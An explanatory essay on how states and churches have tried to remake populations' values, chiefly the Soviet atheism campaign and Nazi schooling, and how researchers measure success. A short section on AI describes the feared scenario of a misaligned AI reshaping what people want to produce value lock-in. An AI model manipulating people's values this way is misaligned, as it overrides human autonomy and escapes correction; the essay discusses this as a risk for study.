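# Attempts by states and religions to remake people's values, and what they suggest about AI

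## What a value-remaking project is and how its success is measured

States and religious authorities have often set out to change what whole populations believe and care about. The Soviet leadership hoped to raise a "new man" who would put the collective ahead of himself. In 1492 the Spanish crown made its Jewish subjects choose between baptism and exile, and after 1945 the Allied powers occupying Germany tried to educate a generation out of Nazism. Historians, political scientists and economists disagree about how often those efforts worked, partly because they mean different things by "worked".

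### What counts as a project

A value-remaking project is a deliberate, organised attempt by a state or religious authority to change what a population values or believes. Many changes in values don't qualify because nobody planned them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on whether advanced artificial intelligence could fix a society's values in place, gives two examples. Agriculture led people to live close together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchical politics and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, though nobody took up farming for that purpose. Much later, the printing press helped Protestantism to spread.

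The organisers of a value-remaking project try to change people's values themselves, and they normally hold some power over the people who decline. Ordinary persuasion is also deliberate, but it usually appeals to values that the audience already has. A party that promises lower taxes, for example, assumes that voters like keeping their money. It also has rivals who answer back, and voters can ignore it without being punished.

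Schooling is harder to separate from value-remaking projects, since every school system teaches values. Democracies too want their pupils to believe in tolerance and elections, and one could fairly call all schooling indoctrination that differs only in degree. Ordinary schooling starts to become a value-remaking project when the authorities mean to replace what parents believe, and the case is clearer when pupils may not argue. A teacher who asks her class to weigh two accounts of a revolution is in a different position from one who would lose her job for mentioning the second. By this definition, some democracies have run value-remaking projects, whatever one thinks of their aims. The French Third Republic, for example, took religious instruction out of state primary schools in the 1880s, partly to win the loyalty of children in Catholic villages to the republic.

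The organisers of these projects have drawn on a fairly short list of instruments, usually several at once:

- Control of schools and media: Stalin personally edited and approved school textbooks.
- Youth organisations: the Soviet Pioneers took in children from about the age of nine and organised their afternoons and summers.
- Substitute rituals: East Germany promoted the *Jugendweihe*, a secular coming-of-age ceremony, as a rival to church confirmation.
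- Career rewards and penalties: England's Test Act of 1673 reserved public office for people who took communion in the Anglican church.
- Violence: the Bolsheviks shot or imprisoned thousands of clergy in the two decades after 1917.
- Small-group criticism: in the Yan'an Rectification Movement of 1942–44, Chinese Communist cadres confessed their own errors in study groups and criticised each other's.

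### Four standards of success

Some of these instruments can change behaviour within a week, but they may not change anything else. Their success can be judged by four standards, each more demanding than the last. Outward compliance means people do and say what the authorities demand, whatever they privately believe. Internalisation means they hold the value privately, so that it guides their conduct when no one is checking. Transmission means their children come to hold it too. Survival means the value lasts after the schooling, rewards and threats behind it have gone.

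Experimental evidence supports distinguishing compliance from internalisation. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, the social psychologist Kelman (2006) looked back on studies he began in the 1950s. In the earliest, seventh-grade pupils heard a message about comic books that went against their own opinion, and then wrote essays on the subject. Some were strongly encouraged to support the message, including with an attractive and certain reward, while others had much more freedom to write what they liked. The pupils under pressure conformed more in their essays, but questionnaires from before and after showed that the freer group's attitudes had changed more.

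Kelman found the division between public conformity and private acceptance too simple. Religious converts and people who had gone through "thought reform" had clearly changed their beliefs, yet their new beliefs still depended on outside support. He called this in-between process identification. In identification, a person adopts a belief to maintain a relationship that is part of how she sees herself, whether with a leader or a group. To test this scheme, he had Black college freshmen each listen to one of four recorded interviews about school segregation. Depending on the recording, the speaker came across as controlling things the students needed, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then completed three questionnaires, one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker only in mind, and one with neither. Agreement with the controlling speaker depended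 on surveillance, agreement with the attractive speaker depended on having him in mind, and agreement with the credible speaker depended on neither.

These were single recordings played to students, which is very different from twenty years of schooling, and Kelman built the original model for such one-off messages. Still, identification may be a reason to test internalisation and survival separately. A young woman may sincerely believe in a youth league's cause, and act on it unobserved, for as long as the league is her circle of friends. When the league dissolves, she may stop believing in the cause.

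The order of the standards is only a rule of thumb. A forced convert may never believe but still raise children who do, because he takes them to church every week and keeps his doubts to himself. A project that fails with one generation may therefore still succeed with the next.

An invented case shows how a project can succeed by one standard and fail by another. Suppose the government of a country called Arvenia decides that its citizens should stop honouring their ancestors at household shrines and honour the founders of the republic instead. Police collect the shrines. Schools and workplaces hold a Founders' Day, foremen record who stays away, and within five years 95 per cent of adults attend. After thirty years perhaps four in ten people, mostly those who went through the new schools, sincerely believe the shrines are backward. Some of them teach their children this, but many leave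 their children with a grandmother who keeps a shrine in a cupboard. In the fortieth year the government falls. Nobody takes attendance any more, Founders' Day shrinks to a speech and a day off, and ten years later most households have a shrine again. A visitor who looked only at attendance in the thirtieth year would have judged the project a great success. It achieved almost complete outward compliance and partial internalisation, but it failed on survival.

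Researchers can use survival as a standard only where the pressure has stopped. Where a church or dynasty kept up the pressure for centuries, nobody can say what people would have believed without it. Collapsed regimes make up most of the sample, and they may have been worse than average at winning people over, which could be one reason they collapsed.

### How researchers look for private belief

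Researchers can measure compliance mostly by counting. For the other standards, researchers need to know what people think when they have no reason to pretend.

People living under a repressive government have good reason to doubt a researcher's promise that their answers will be anonymous. Social or political pressure may lead them to state preferences they do not hold, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Survey researchers use a technique called the list experiment to get round this. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) are unusually frank about how the technique can go wrong.

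In January 2015 they divided a national sample of about 1,600 Russians into two groups at random. One group saw the names of three politicians; the other saw the same three names plus Vladimir Putin's. Respondents had to say how many of the politicians they supported, but not which ones, so an interviewer could not generally tell what any individual thought of Putin. The group without Putin on its list supported 1.11 politicians on average and the group with him 1.92. Since chance alone decided who saw which list, the difference estimates his support:

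1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81, or 81 per cent.

When asked directly, 86 per cent supported him. The gap was small enough to be due to chance, so there was little sign that people were lying to pollsters.

When the team repeated the exercise in March 2021, 63 per cent of respondents supported Putin when asked directly, but only 40 per cent did according to the same list. The researchers also ran placebo lists for people about whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie, and found similar gaps. Support for Fidel Castro fell from 56 per cent on the direct question to 34 per cent on the list, and support for the long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, measured that June, fell from 61 to 39. Respondents seem to undercount as lists get longer, an effect survey researchers call artificial deflation, and this could account for most or all of Putin's apparent shortfall. Frye and colleagues lean towards the view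 that he was roughly as popular as the polls suggested, though they say they cannot be definitive. Without the placebo lists, they might have published a strong and quite possibly wrong claim that nearly a quarter of Russians were hiding their opposition.

Even a perfect measure of a president's approval would fall short of what a study of value-remaking needs. Approval can change quickly (Putin's, as measured by asking people directly, rose by 15 points in the year to June 2022), whereas the organisers of these projects usually target something that changes more slowly, such as whether people believe in God.

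#### Comparing generations

Cohort studies compare people who were children under a project with people who were too old or too young for it. If the schooling worked, the values of those exposed to it should differ noticeably from those of people born earlier or later. Ideally, the surveys are done once people can answer honestly without risk.

The weakness here is that age and generation are easy to confuse. Suppose that pollsters in 1995 visit a country with a long history of atheist schooling and find 30-year-olds much less devout than 70-year-olds. The schooling could explain it. So could a tendency of people to turn to religion as they grow old, in which case the 30-year-olds may look just like their grandparents in forty years' time. Repeating the survey later helps less than one might expect, because the mood of the whole country may have shifted in between, and arithmetic ties the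 three quantities together:

age = year of survey − year of birth.

Devotion can be modelled as changing by *a* for each year of age, *p* for each calendar year and *c* for each later year of birth. Adding any number *k* to *a* and *c* and subtracting it from *p* leaves the predictions unchanged, because age minus survey year plus birth year is always zero. The new values fit every survey exactly as well as the old ones, so more data of the same sort cannot show which are right.

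Ageing is hard to separate from the effects of a reform only when the trend is steady. If devotion drops abruptly between children who started school just before a reform and children who started just after it, ageing is a poor explanation, because one year of age rarely causes so sudden a change. A war or a famine that hit the same school years might still be to blame. Where there is no abrupt change, researchers have to rely on an outside assumption, for instance that people do not become less religious as they age, and their result depends on that assumption being right.

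#### Accidents of history

A natural experiment is a historical accident that exposes similar people to different regimes. The favourite example is Germany, which split in 1949 into a communist East and a capitalist West and reunited in 1990. Later differences between easterners and westerners may not all be due to communism.

Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, found that East and West Germans were much less alike to begin with than comparisons between them assume. Many social and economic statistics from before the Second World War already differ across the later border. The war and the occupying forces then affected the two sides differently. Before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, a fifth of the East's population fled to the West, and those who left were not a random sample.

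If religious people and opponents of communism were more likely to leave East Germany, it would have looked more atheist and more socialist by 1990 even if its schools had persuaded nobody. Becker and colleagues ask for a more cautious reading of the German studies, which seems right. Where pre-war figures exist, researchers can check how much of a difference predates the division, but those figures don't show who left afterwards.

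#### What people do when the pressure stops

Survey answers take little effort to give, so people's conduct after a regime falls may be better evidence of what they value. Researchers can look at whether parents baptise their children once baptism no longer harms a career, and whether people keep celebrating the old regime's holidays at their own expense. But the end of one pressure seldom leaves people free of all pressure. A new government has approved opinions of its own, and a returning church may bring schools and jobs with it. Inaction is also hard to interpret. People in a village may stay away from church after decades of official atheism because they no longer believe, or only because they have no priest.

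Whether a project's values appear to have survived also depends on the year they are measured. In polling of reunited Germany, Gallup found the share of Christians falling in the West and rising in the East, though it was still higher in the West. A researcher could cite the remaining gap as a sign that East German atheism outlasted the East German state, or cite the narrowing as a sign of slow reversion, meaning the return of earlier values once pressure is lifted. Either conclusion would go beyond the data, because the polls record what people say rather than what they do, and migration between the two halves could narrow the gap without anyone changing their mind. In the same polling, confidence in the police was 11 points higher in the West than in the East in 2008–10, nearly twenty years after reunification, but that gap has since become much smaller.

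### Why the record bears on AI

Because the evidence is so uncertain, two readings of the history remain plausible. One is that value-remaking projects mostly fail, producing compliance that ends when the pressure ends. The other is that they succeed under certain conditions, which the famous failures happened to lack.

The choice between them matters for AI because of a fear about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not endorse. Instead of overpowering people, such a system might change what they want until they endorse a future they would earlier have refused. The outcome could be value lock-in, where one set of values is so entrenched that later change is practically impossible. Past projects by states and churches are the nearest evidence on whether anyone can change a population's values in this way. One view is that AI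 removes the old obstacles. Forethought points out that AI systems would not age or die and could replace the human supporters on whom every past regime relied, though it was writing about how institutions keep their values, not how they convert people. The opposing view is that the main obstacles were people's families and their resentment of pressure, and that a more skilled persuader would face them too.

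## The Soviet new man and the case that such projects fail

People who doubt that states can remake values usually point first to the Soviet Union. For about seventy years, one party ran the country's schools, newspapers and police, and openly aimed to produce a new kind of person. People who kept the old values could lose their careers, and in the 1930s some lost their lives. Yet after twenty years of party rule, more than half of Soviet adults still told a government official that they believed in God, and once the state collapsed, hardly anyone called themselves an atheist. If a government with that much power did not get the people it wanted, weaker ones can hardly expect to do better.

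The argument is easiest to check for religion, because the party had the definite goal of having no believers at all, and its own statisticians once tried to measure its progress.

### The person the party wanted

The usual English translation of *novy sovetsky chelovek* is "new Soviet man", although *chelovek* means a person of either sex. Evans's encyclopedia entry *Soviet Man* traces the idea to Marx, who expected people's attitudes to change once a revolution had changed the economy. Lenin and Stalin held instead that the party had to work on people's values directly, even under socialism.

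The party set out its list of virtues most fully in the "moral code of the builder of communism", part of its 1961 programme. The builder was to be educated and hard-working, to put the collective first, to love his country and to stay unfailingly loyal to the party. The party regarded religion, corruption and drunkenness as leftovers from the old society that would die out on the way to full communism.

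Early Bolsheviks expected new institutions to do much of the work of changing people's values. In *Dreams of Secularization*, the sociologist Froese (2008) reconstructs their reasoning about religion. They thought churches survived because rulers funded them in exchange for a blessing. Once the state withdrew its money and favour, the churches would collapse, and people who no longer grew up in them would gradually become unbelievers. Schools and factories would speed this up, since the party assumed that nobody could accept both modern science and God.

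The Bolsheviks withdrew the money and built the schools and factories, but religious belief persisted. In the early 1930s Emelian Yaroslavsky, who ran the campaign against religion, told Stalin that religion was like a nail that goes deeper the harder one hits it.

The party's success with the other virtues is harder to judge. Evans reports that in the decades after Stalin's death people seem to have relied more and more on bribes, connections and exchanges of favours, and that party ideologists complained increasingly about amoral behaviour. They could no longer easily blame it on tsarism, because fewer citizens had lived under a tsar. This is weak evidence for the pessimistic reading. Nobody had measured how collectivist Russians were in 1917, and shortages can lead people to trade favours whatever their values, as when someone can get shoes only through a cousin who works in the shop.

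### The campaign for atheism

The best-documented part of the project is the attempt to replace religion with "scientific atheism", the party's name for its own view of the world. Froese's *Forced Secularization in Soviet Russia* treats scientific atheism as a state church in all but name. It had preachers, holy days and a promise of salvation on earth, and the state suppressed its competitors.

The preachers belonged to Yaroslavsky's League of Militant Atheists. By its own count the League grew from 87,000 members in 1926 to 5.67 million in 1932. Froese doubts the second figure, since it would make the League three times the size of the Communist Party. The League then adopted a five-year plan to set up a million local cells by 1937, with one in every factory, school and collective farm, but it never came close. Even if the membership figure was accurate, the League had fewer than six members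 for each planned cell, and about half of its members lived in Moscow and Leningrad.

The state's own measures were more effective, at least in changing what people did. Russia had 54,000 Orthodox churches in 1914 and 4,200 in 1941. Officials replaced the seven-day week with a six-day one, so that Sunday usually fell on a working day. They also declared 25 and 26 December "Days of Industrialisation", when everyone had to go to work. Teachers sometimes told children to convert one family member to atheism. In one grammar exercise, pupils recited that the mullah does not understand the Koran and reads prayers for money.

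After the Second World War, the Soviet authorities killed far fewer believers and put more effort into offering them a substitute for religion. In Estonia they introduced a summer coming-of-age festival to compete with church confirmation. The festival drew 36 young people in 1957 and 7,000 in 1961. Confirmations fell from 10,000 to 2,730 over the same four years, and to 488 by 1970.

Nobody kept statistics on church attendance, but the economist Laurence Iannaccone reconstructed them from a survey that asked Russians how often they and their parents had gone to church when they were children. Attendance dropped steeply in the late 1920s, then fell slowly until 1985. By 1970 about 4 per cent of parents went, and only half of those took their children. In western Europe children attend at least as often as their parents, because devout parents bring them. Russian parents who still went to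 church probably left their children at home to protect the children's prospects.

If outward compliance were the only standard, then, the campaign would count as a success.

### The 1937 census

In the January 1937 census, the government asked everyone aged 16 or over about religion. Froese credits Yaroslavsky with the idea, but a secret 1955 memorandum from the state statistical office, *О численности верующих в СССР и их распределении по религиям* ("On the number of believers in the USSR and their distribution by religion"), says that Stalin proposed the question himself. *Pravda* told readers on the day of the census that the number of believers would be very small.

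Corley (1994), in *Believers' Responses to the 1937 and 1939 Soviet Censuses*, set out the results after Russian scholars had got into the archives. Of 98,411,132 adults, 55,277,049 called themselves believers:

55,277,049 ÷ 98,411,132 = 0.56, or 56 per cent.

Another 43 per cent said they did not believe, and fewer than 1 per cent gave no answer.

The head of the census lost his post in May, and the government annulled the census in September. *The Lost Census*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, recounts that *Pravda* printed an official statement accusing the organisers of crude violations of statistical science. No later Soviet census asked about religion. The population total also exposed how many people had died under Stalin, which was reason enough for the government to suppress the census, so the cover-up does not prove that the figure on religion was both true and humiliating.

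#### How far to trust the answers

Soviet citizens had reasons to deny believing in God in the 1937 census. Rumours spread that the state would tax or deport believers and expel their children from school. Some people hid or left home until the census-takers had gone.

People also had reasons to declare themselves believers. Some believers had heard that if enough of them did so, the League of Nations would ask why the churches were shut and the government would have to reopen them. The 1955 memorandum mentions many reports of young people who claimed to be believers to avoid quarrelling with their parents. Others apparently answered "Orthodox" only to make clear that they were not Muslims or Baptists.

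Corley concludes that the figures are accurate within the normal margin for such a large survey, partly because they match what objective observers might have expected. That is a weak test, because the observers were guessing. Fear of the police was probably stronger than fear of an argument at home, so the 56 per cent figure seems more likely to be too low than too high, but no one can say by how much.

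#### What the ages show

Religious belief differed greatly between generations, which the national figure does not show. The table gives the share of each age group who declared themselves believers, excluding those who did not answer. The first column of percentages is Corley's, and the other two are calculated from his published counts.

| Age in 1937 | All | Literate | Illiterate |
|---|---|---|---|
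| 16–19 | 35% | 32% | 71% |
| 20–29 | 44% | 38% | 75% |
| 30–39 | 52% | 44% | 79% |
| 40–49 | 64% | 52% | 84% |
| 50–59 | 78% | 65% | 89% |
| 60–69 | 88% | 79% | 93% |
| 70 and over | 93% | 87% | 94% |

About six in ten of the adults counted were at least ten years old when the Bolsheviks took power, so the 56 per cent figure mostly reflects people who had never attended Soviet schools. The campaign looks much less like a failure among those who had, since only about a third of the 16- to 19-year-olds said they believed.

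Literacy alone does not explain the gap. People over seventy who could read were nearly as devout as those who couldn't, but literate teenagers were less than half as likely as illiterate ones to profess belief. Something else had changed between the two generations, and atheist schooling is an obvious candidate. But literate teenagers also had the most to lose from admitting belief, because they had careers ahead of them. Some teenagers clearly preferred not to answer, since 16- to 19-year-olds made up a tenth of adults but 44 per cent of those who left the question blank. These blanks hardly affect the result, because even if all the 16- to 19-year-olds who left them had been believers, the share of believers in their age group would have risen only from 35 to 38 per cent.

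Some of the gap may be due to age rather than upbringing. But age is unlikely to explain most of it, because that would mean only about a third of Russian teenagers were believers under the tsars too.

The campaign's results also varied widely between communities, which suggests that other factors contributed to them. Among Jews, believers in their fifties outnumbered believers aged 16 to 19 by more than 21 to one, while among Muslims and Protestants the ratio was below two to one.

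#### Measured against 1900

Froese himself notes that nearly everyone in the territories that became the Soviet Union was a believer in 1900, so 56 per cent is a dramatic fall. Yaroslavsky and Stalin regarded it as a defeat because they were aiming for zero, but most governments would consider it a success to shift such an old conviction by forty points in two decades.

The fall was probably smaller than it looks, because the two figures measure different things. In the 1897 census, the last under the tsars, officials recorded a religion for every subject. Census-takers in 1937 had instructions to ask whether a person was a believer now, and to ignore the faith in which he or his parents had been registered. Many people registered as Orthodox in 1900 might have hesitated over that question. Church attendance in imperial Russia was low by European standards.

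Some of the change might also have happened without any campaign. Millions of Soviet citizens learned to read, moved to towns and took factory jobs. In western Europe, churchgoing has often declined alongside such changes, even where the state left the churches alone.

### The later Soviet decades

The figures from after 1937 are worse for the case that such projects fail. In the second half of the 1960s, Soviet researchers questioned 60,000 people in the Voronezh region, south of Moscow, and classed only 22 per cent as convinced or wavering believers. The share was 1 per cent among people with a secondary education and zero among graduates.

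Froese does not trust the survey, and some of his reasons are good. The survey classed 12 per cent of its sample as active atheists, meaning people who tried to convert others. Applied to the whole country, that would be 29 million people, but the League's successor, the Knowledge Society, had only 1.8 million members. Klimova and Molostova, who worked through the archives of Soviet sociology of religion, report that the state expected its sociologists both to find out how religious people were and to propose ways of making them less so. A graduate with a good job therefore had good reason to hide her faith from a sociologist.

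Froese prefers an estimate from the *World Christian Encyclopedia*, a reference work on religious membership, that around half the Soviet population were believers in 1970. He gives the figure as 52 per cent in his text and 48 per cent in his table. A rough calculation from the 1937 census suggests a figure between his estimate and the Soviet one. It assumes that people kept for life the answers they gave that year, and that those who came of age afterwards were no more religious than the teenagers of 1937. On those assumptions, the deaths of older people would have reduced the share of believers to around 40 per cent or lower by the late 1960s. War, fear and changes in belief could each have moved the true figure far from that.

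### The revival after 1991

The strongest evidence that such projects fail comes from the end of the Soviet Union. *After Atheism* (Froese, 2004) compares religious affiliation in the fifteen republics in 1970 and 1995. In Russia, the share of people affiliated with a religion rose from 49 to 66 per cent, and the share of atheists fell from 23 to 5 per cent. On average across the republics, affiliation rose by 21 percentage points and atheism fell by 12. After seventy years of propaganda, almost no one seems to have been willing to defend atheism.

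The same figures also show that the churches had only partly recovered by 1995. If nearly all Russians belonged to a religion in 1900, the share who did had regained only about a third of what it lost up to 1970. The Orthodox Church's share of the population fell from 76 per cent in 1900 to 28 per cent in 1970, then rose to 51 per cent in 1995. About three in ten Russians in 1995 neither professed the atheism the party had taught nor belonged to any religion, a group that had hardly existed at the start of the century.

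Lithuania's Catholics did better, falling from 90 to 65 per cent but recovering to 83 by 1995. Froese attributes this to the Catholic Church taking its orders from abroad and having become a means of opposing the regime, whereas the Orthodox Church had served the tsars and then ended up serving the Communists.

All of these numbers come from the same encyclopedia, and none is reliable to the nearest percentage point. According to the encyclopedia, churches and religious workers collect the data quietly through a large, decentralised investigation. They have an interest in the result, and in 1970 they were counting members in a country where admitting to membership could end a career. Froese's two articles don't quite agree even though they use the same edition. In one, 28 per cent of Russians in 1970 were Orthodox and another 31 per cent were other kinds of Christian, for a total of 59 per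 cent. In the other, only 49 per cent belonged to any religion. The 31 per cent includes "crypto-Christians", who concealed their faith, so the categories presumably overlap.

Affiliation is also different from belief. Froese reads the sudden revival as a sign of preference falsification, meaning that people had believed all along and could finally say so. That must be true of many. But after 1991 several of the new governments favoured particular churches, and a Russian who had called himself an atheist in 1970 because it was expected of him might have called himself Orthodox in 1995 for much the same reason. He would appear in the statistics as a convert even though he had never thought much about God.

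### Why atheism did not catch on

Froese's explanation starts from the theory that a church funded and protected by the state does not need to please anyone, so its clergy grow lazy and its members indifferent. He argues that scientific atheism had the same weakness. Officials promoted it because they had orders to, and nobody had to find out whether it appealed to people.

Its lecturers were often ignorant of both religion and science. They had no answer when audiences asked why a socialist country had so many neglected children, or how official materialism fitted with recent physics. Real scientists kept away, and despite generous funding, only three people defended doctoral dissertations on scientific atheism between 1957 and 1963.

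Froese also thought the doctrine was hard to believe. The party called it a science but let no one dispute it, and used it to attack views that believers did not hold. Propagandists told peasants to choose between prayers and tractors, but the peasants fixed crosses to the tractors, and priests held thanksgiving services when new ones arrived. The party had copied so much from the church that some people took its creed for another religion. A Yugoslav visitor to Lenin's tomb in the 1940s saw women in shawls cross themselves as they went in.

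Much of this seems plausible, but the evidence is anecdotes about bad propaganda, which sometimes works. East Germany's Communists taught a similar doctrine through similar officials, and East Germans became one of the least religious peoples in the world.

The revival also poses a problem for Froese's theory. If state protection weakens a creed, religion should have grown fastest after 1991 where many churches competed freely, but Froese found that it did not. Across the republics, the correlation between religious diversity and growth was −0.19, and between state restriction and growth it was 0.11. Both signs are the opposite of what the theory predicts, and neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. Much of the growth went to dominant churches that enjoyed official favour. Froese answers that atheism was also a competitor, and that the old churches grew quickly because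 their main rival had just disappeared. He may be right, but a theory that can also explain the opposite of what it predicted is not much help in predicting which future projects will fail.

He also mentions a simpler explanation but gives it less weight. Atheism was the creed of a particular party, and when the party's economy and government failed, the creed collapsed too. If that is the main reason, the disappearance of the atheists may be better evidence of how the Soviet project ended than of whether its teaching had ever persuaded anyone.

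### Levada's "simple Soviet man"

The sociologist Yuri Levada thought that the Soviet Union had produced a new kind of person, but not the kind it had promised. Moscow State University dismissed him in 1969 for his political views. Twenty years later, as controls loosened, he and his colleagues began a series of surveys on what he called the "simple Soviet man", and they published the results in a 1993 book.

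Levada thought that Soviet institutions had formed a type of person on whom the system in turn depended. This person had learned to go along in public with whatever the authorities required and keep his other thoughts private, a habit Levada called "doublethink", after Orwell. Other writers call the type Homo Sovieticus, usually as an insult. If Levada was right, preference falsification had over decades become part of people's character, and the Soviet project had changed people profoundly without giving them the values it was meant to instil.

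Levada expected this type of person to die out. In an interview with the journalist Trudolyubov, Levada's successor Lev Gudkov explained that the type belonged mainly to the generation born between about 1917 and 1928. Levada thought that people who grew up in the slack 1970s would want other things, and that the system would fall apart for lack of suitable people.

The Soviet system did collapse, but Levada later conceded that the Soviet type of person had survived it. Gudkov estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of Russians today fit the type and that 60 per cent have some of its features. He sees it in the 70 per cent who told his pollsters that Stalin had played a positive role in history, and in how few Russians join protests.

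The political scientist Sharafutdinova objects that this reasoning is circular, because the regime produces the person and the person sustains the regime. She argues that it leaves no room for change and excuses Russia's rulers by blaming the masses. In *Was There a "Simple Soviet" Person?* (2019), she argues that Levada's view of personality was already out of date. He had taken from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons the idea that a society instils its values in its members, whereas psychologists now pay more attention to circumstances and people's own choices. She prefers the work of Natalya Kozlova, who studied Soviet people by interpreting their own writing, including family letters.

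Gudkov replies that the Soviet man is a model, like the ideal gas in physics, and that no living person fits it exactly. He says he looks for it in himself and his friends as much as in anyone else. He more or less accepts the charge of circularity, saying that you cannot tell cause from effect in a social process of this kind.

Gudkov's account of the protests is less convincing. When Trudolyubov pointed out that demonstrating in Russia is dangerous, Gudkov answered that people stay out of politics because of a deep taboo, not because they fear police violence. But he also said that 53 per cent of Russians had been ready to protest against a rise in the retirement age, and that the share fell to about 25 per cent after the police arrested the organisers. A taboo from the 1930s would not come and go so quickly. People who had noticed the arrests would answer that way, and so might people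 who had never lived under Communism.

Levada had nothing from before 1917 to compare his surveys with. Even if they described Russians in 1989 accurately, they could not show which habits the Soviet state had created and which already existed under the tsars.

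## Nazi schooling, East German atheism and the case that such projects can work

Germany's two dictatorships provide the comparison groups that Levada lacked. The Nazis ruled for only twelve years, so Germans who grew up under them can be compared with people a little older or younger. The Communists later ruled only the east of the country, so people there can be compared with West Germans.

Both cases support the view that a government can remake values, but it has to reach children before their opinions settle and keep rival teachers away from them. It does better if its message builds on something people already believe. On this view, the Soviet campaign against religion looks like a failure partly because observers expected it to win over adults. A regime may not need to win anyone over if it can stop parents from handing down the old values, because their children will then have nothing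 to go back to when the regime falls.

### The generation that went to school under Hitler

Nazi schools taught racial hatred across the whole curriculum. Membership of the Hitler Youth was compulsory, and 45 of the 105 pages in its official training handbook covered racial ideology. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for the effects of this teaching half a century later.

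They used the 1996 and 2006 rounds of Germany's General Social Survey, which asked seven questions about Jews. After leaving out anyone without German parents and grandparents, they had about 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. They scored each answer from 1 to 7, with 7 always the most hostile. Their broad measure of anti-Semitism is a person's average score over the seven questions.

They also counted "committed anti-Semites", defined as respondents who scored at least 6 on each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims for financial gain. Only about 4 per cent of respondents met this strict definition, whereas 21.5 per cent opposed equal rights for Jews.

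Among people born in the 1930s, about 10 per cent were committed anti-Semites. The share was less than half that among people born in the 1920s or the 1940s, and lower still among those born after 1950. After adjusting for education, sex, size of town and several other differences, Voigtländer and Voth found that the share in the 1930s generation was 5.8 percentage points higher than among everyone else, whose share was 3.6 per cent.

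That comparison somewhat exaggerates how much the 1930s generation stands out, because Germans have generally become less anti-Semitic with each decade of birth and "everyone else" includes people born in the 1970s. When Voigtländer and Voth compared the 1930s generation only with others born before 1950, the gap shrank to 3.9 points, but the 1930s generation's rate was still about double.

Milder prejudice also increased. On the broad measure, people born in the 1930s scored 0.35 points higher than other Germans, and 0.2 points higher than others born before 1950. The difference is statistically significant but not large on a seven-point scale.

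#### Old prejudices

Between 1890 and 1912, several German parties stood for election on a purely anti-Jewish programme. They never won many votes nationally, but in some districts they took more than 40 per cent. Voigtländer and Voth ranked places by how well these parties had done in those elections. Just over 2 per cent of modern respondents in the bottom third of places were committed anti-Semites, compared with nearly 8 per cent in the top third.

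Those figures include respondents of all ages, so on their own they show only that local prejudice can last for a century. To find out what Nazi rule added, Voigtländer and Voth tested whether the 1930s generation stood out more in places where the old parties had been popular. It did. If *v* is the percentage of the vote that those parties won before 1914, their estimate of the generation's lead over other Germans is roughly:

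lead in percentage points = 4.3 + 0.4 × *v*.

The 1930s generation was 4.3 percentage points more likely than other Germans to be committed anti-Semites where the parties had won no votes, and 8.3 points more likely where they had won 10 per cent. The four-point difference is a loose estimate and could plausibly be anywhere from about one to seven points.

Voigtländer and Voth stress how much existing prejudice helped. But an increase of 4.3 points would double the usual share of committed anti-Semites, so the teaching seems to have had some effect even in places without a strong anti-Semitic tradition. This is uncertain partly because they also scored a district as zero if no anti-Semitic party had stood there, and some of those districts may still have been prejudiced.

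Local politics could also limit the regime's influence. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, an earlier working paper by Voigtländer and Voth (2012), found a much weaker effect on Germans who grew up under the Nazis in areas with substantial left-wing support. Children there were presumably more likely to hear another opinion at home or from neighbours. Alfons Heck, who rose to a high position in the Hitler Youth, later wrote that children like him had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition, and few parents were.

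The effect may have outlived the generation that went through the schools. In towns where people born in the 1930s were especially anti-Semitic, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were also more anti-Semitic than the old election results would predict. Parents may have passed on what the schools taught them, or something else about those towns may have made both older and younger people hostile.

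#### Schools or radio

German children heard Nazi propaganda at school, on the radio and in the cinema. Voigtländer and Voth think schooling was probably the most effective of these. They counted radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head in each town, and found that none predicted how much more anti-Semitic the exposed generation had become. The estimates were close to zero and fairly precise.

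Ruling those out leaves schools and the Hitler Youth. Voigtländer and Voth could not test these in the same way because every town had them. They therefore argue by elimination, a method that would also attribute to schooling the effect of anything else that reached the whole country.

The children's ages also fit the schooling explanation less well than expected. Someone born in 1930 spent about nine years in Nazi schools, but someone born in 1939 had barely started when the war ended. Voigtländer and Voth answer that small children readily pick up dislike of outsiders, and that Heck remembered absorbing nationalist lessons at five or six. That may be true, but if schools were the main cause, people born early in the decade should be noticeably more anti-Semitic than those born at the end. The headline comparison treats the whole decade as one group, so it can't show whether they were.

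Radio did affect adults. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) found in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* that Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with access to radio while the Weimar government was broadcasting news favourable to itself. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the radio, they found that the effect reversed within five weeks, in time to raise the Nazi vote in the March election. Later broadcasts helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

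None of this proves that listeners came to believe what they heard. People join a ruling party to advance their careers, and some informers wanted a neighbour's flat. Radio's influence on voters also seems to have been fairly shallow, since whoever controlled the transmitter could apparently undo the other side's work in just over a month.

As with schooling, the effect of broadcasts depended on what people already thought. Adena and colleagues found that anti-Semitic broadcasts worked best where anti-Semitism had a long history, and backfired where it did not. This may help explain why radio made no difference in Voigtländer and Voth's study. If broadcasts made some towns more hostile to Jews and others less so, the average effect could be near zero.

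### Other explanations for the 1930s generation

Ageing alone probably doesn't explain why Germans born in the 1930s were more anti-Semitic than those born later. Its effects are gradual, but the share of committed anti-Semites fell by more than half between people born in the 1930s and those born in the 1940s. Still, people may become more prejudiced, or more outspoken, as they grow old. Those born in the 1930s were between 56 and 76 when the surveys took place, and few Germans born before 1920 were still alive to be compared with them.

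A wartime childhood is harder to rule out as an explanation. Many of these children were bombed out of their homes, lost their fathers or went hungry, while most people born in the 1940s were too young to remember the war. The 1930s generation then grew up in an occupied country whose new authorities told them their parents had taken part in a terrible crime. One of the three questions used to define a committed anti-Semite is whether Jews exploit their status as victims, and a German could easily have acquired that grievance in 1955 without learning it at school.

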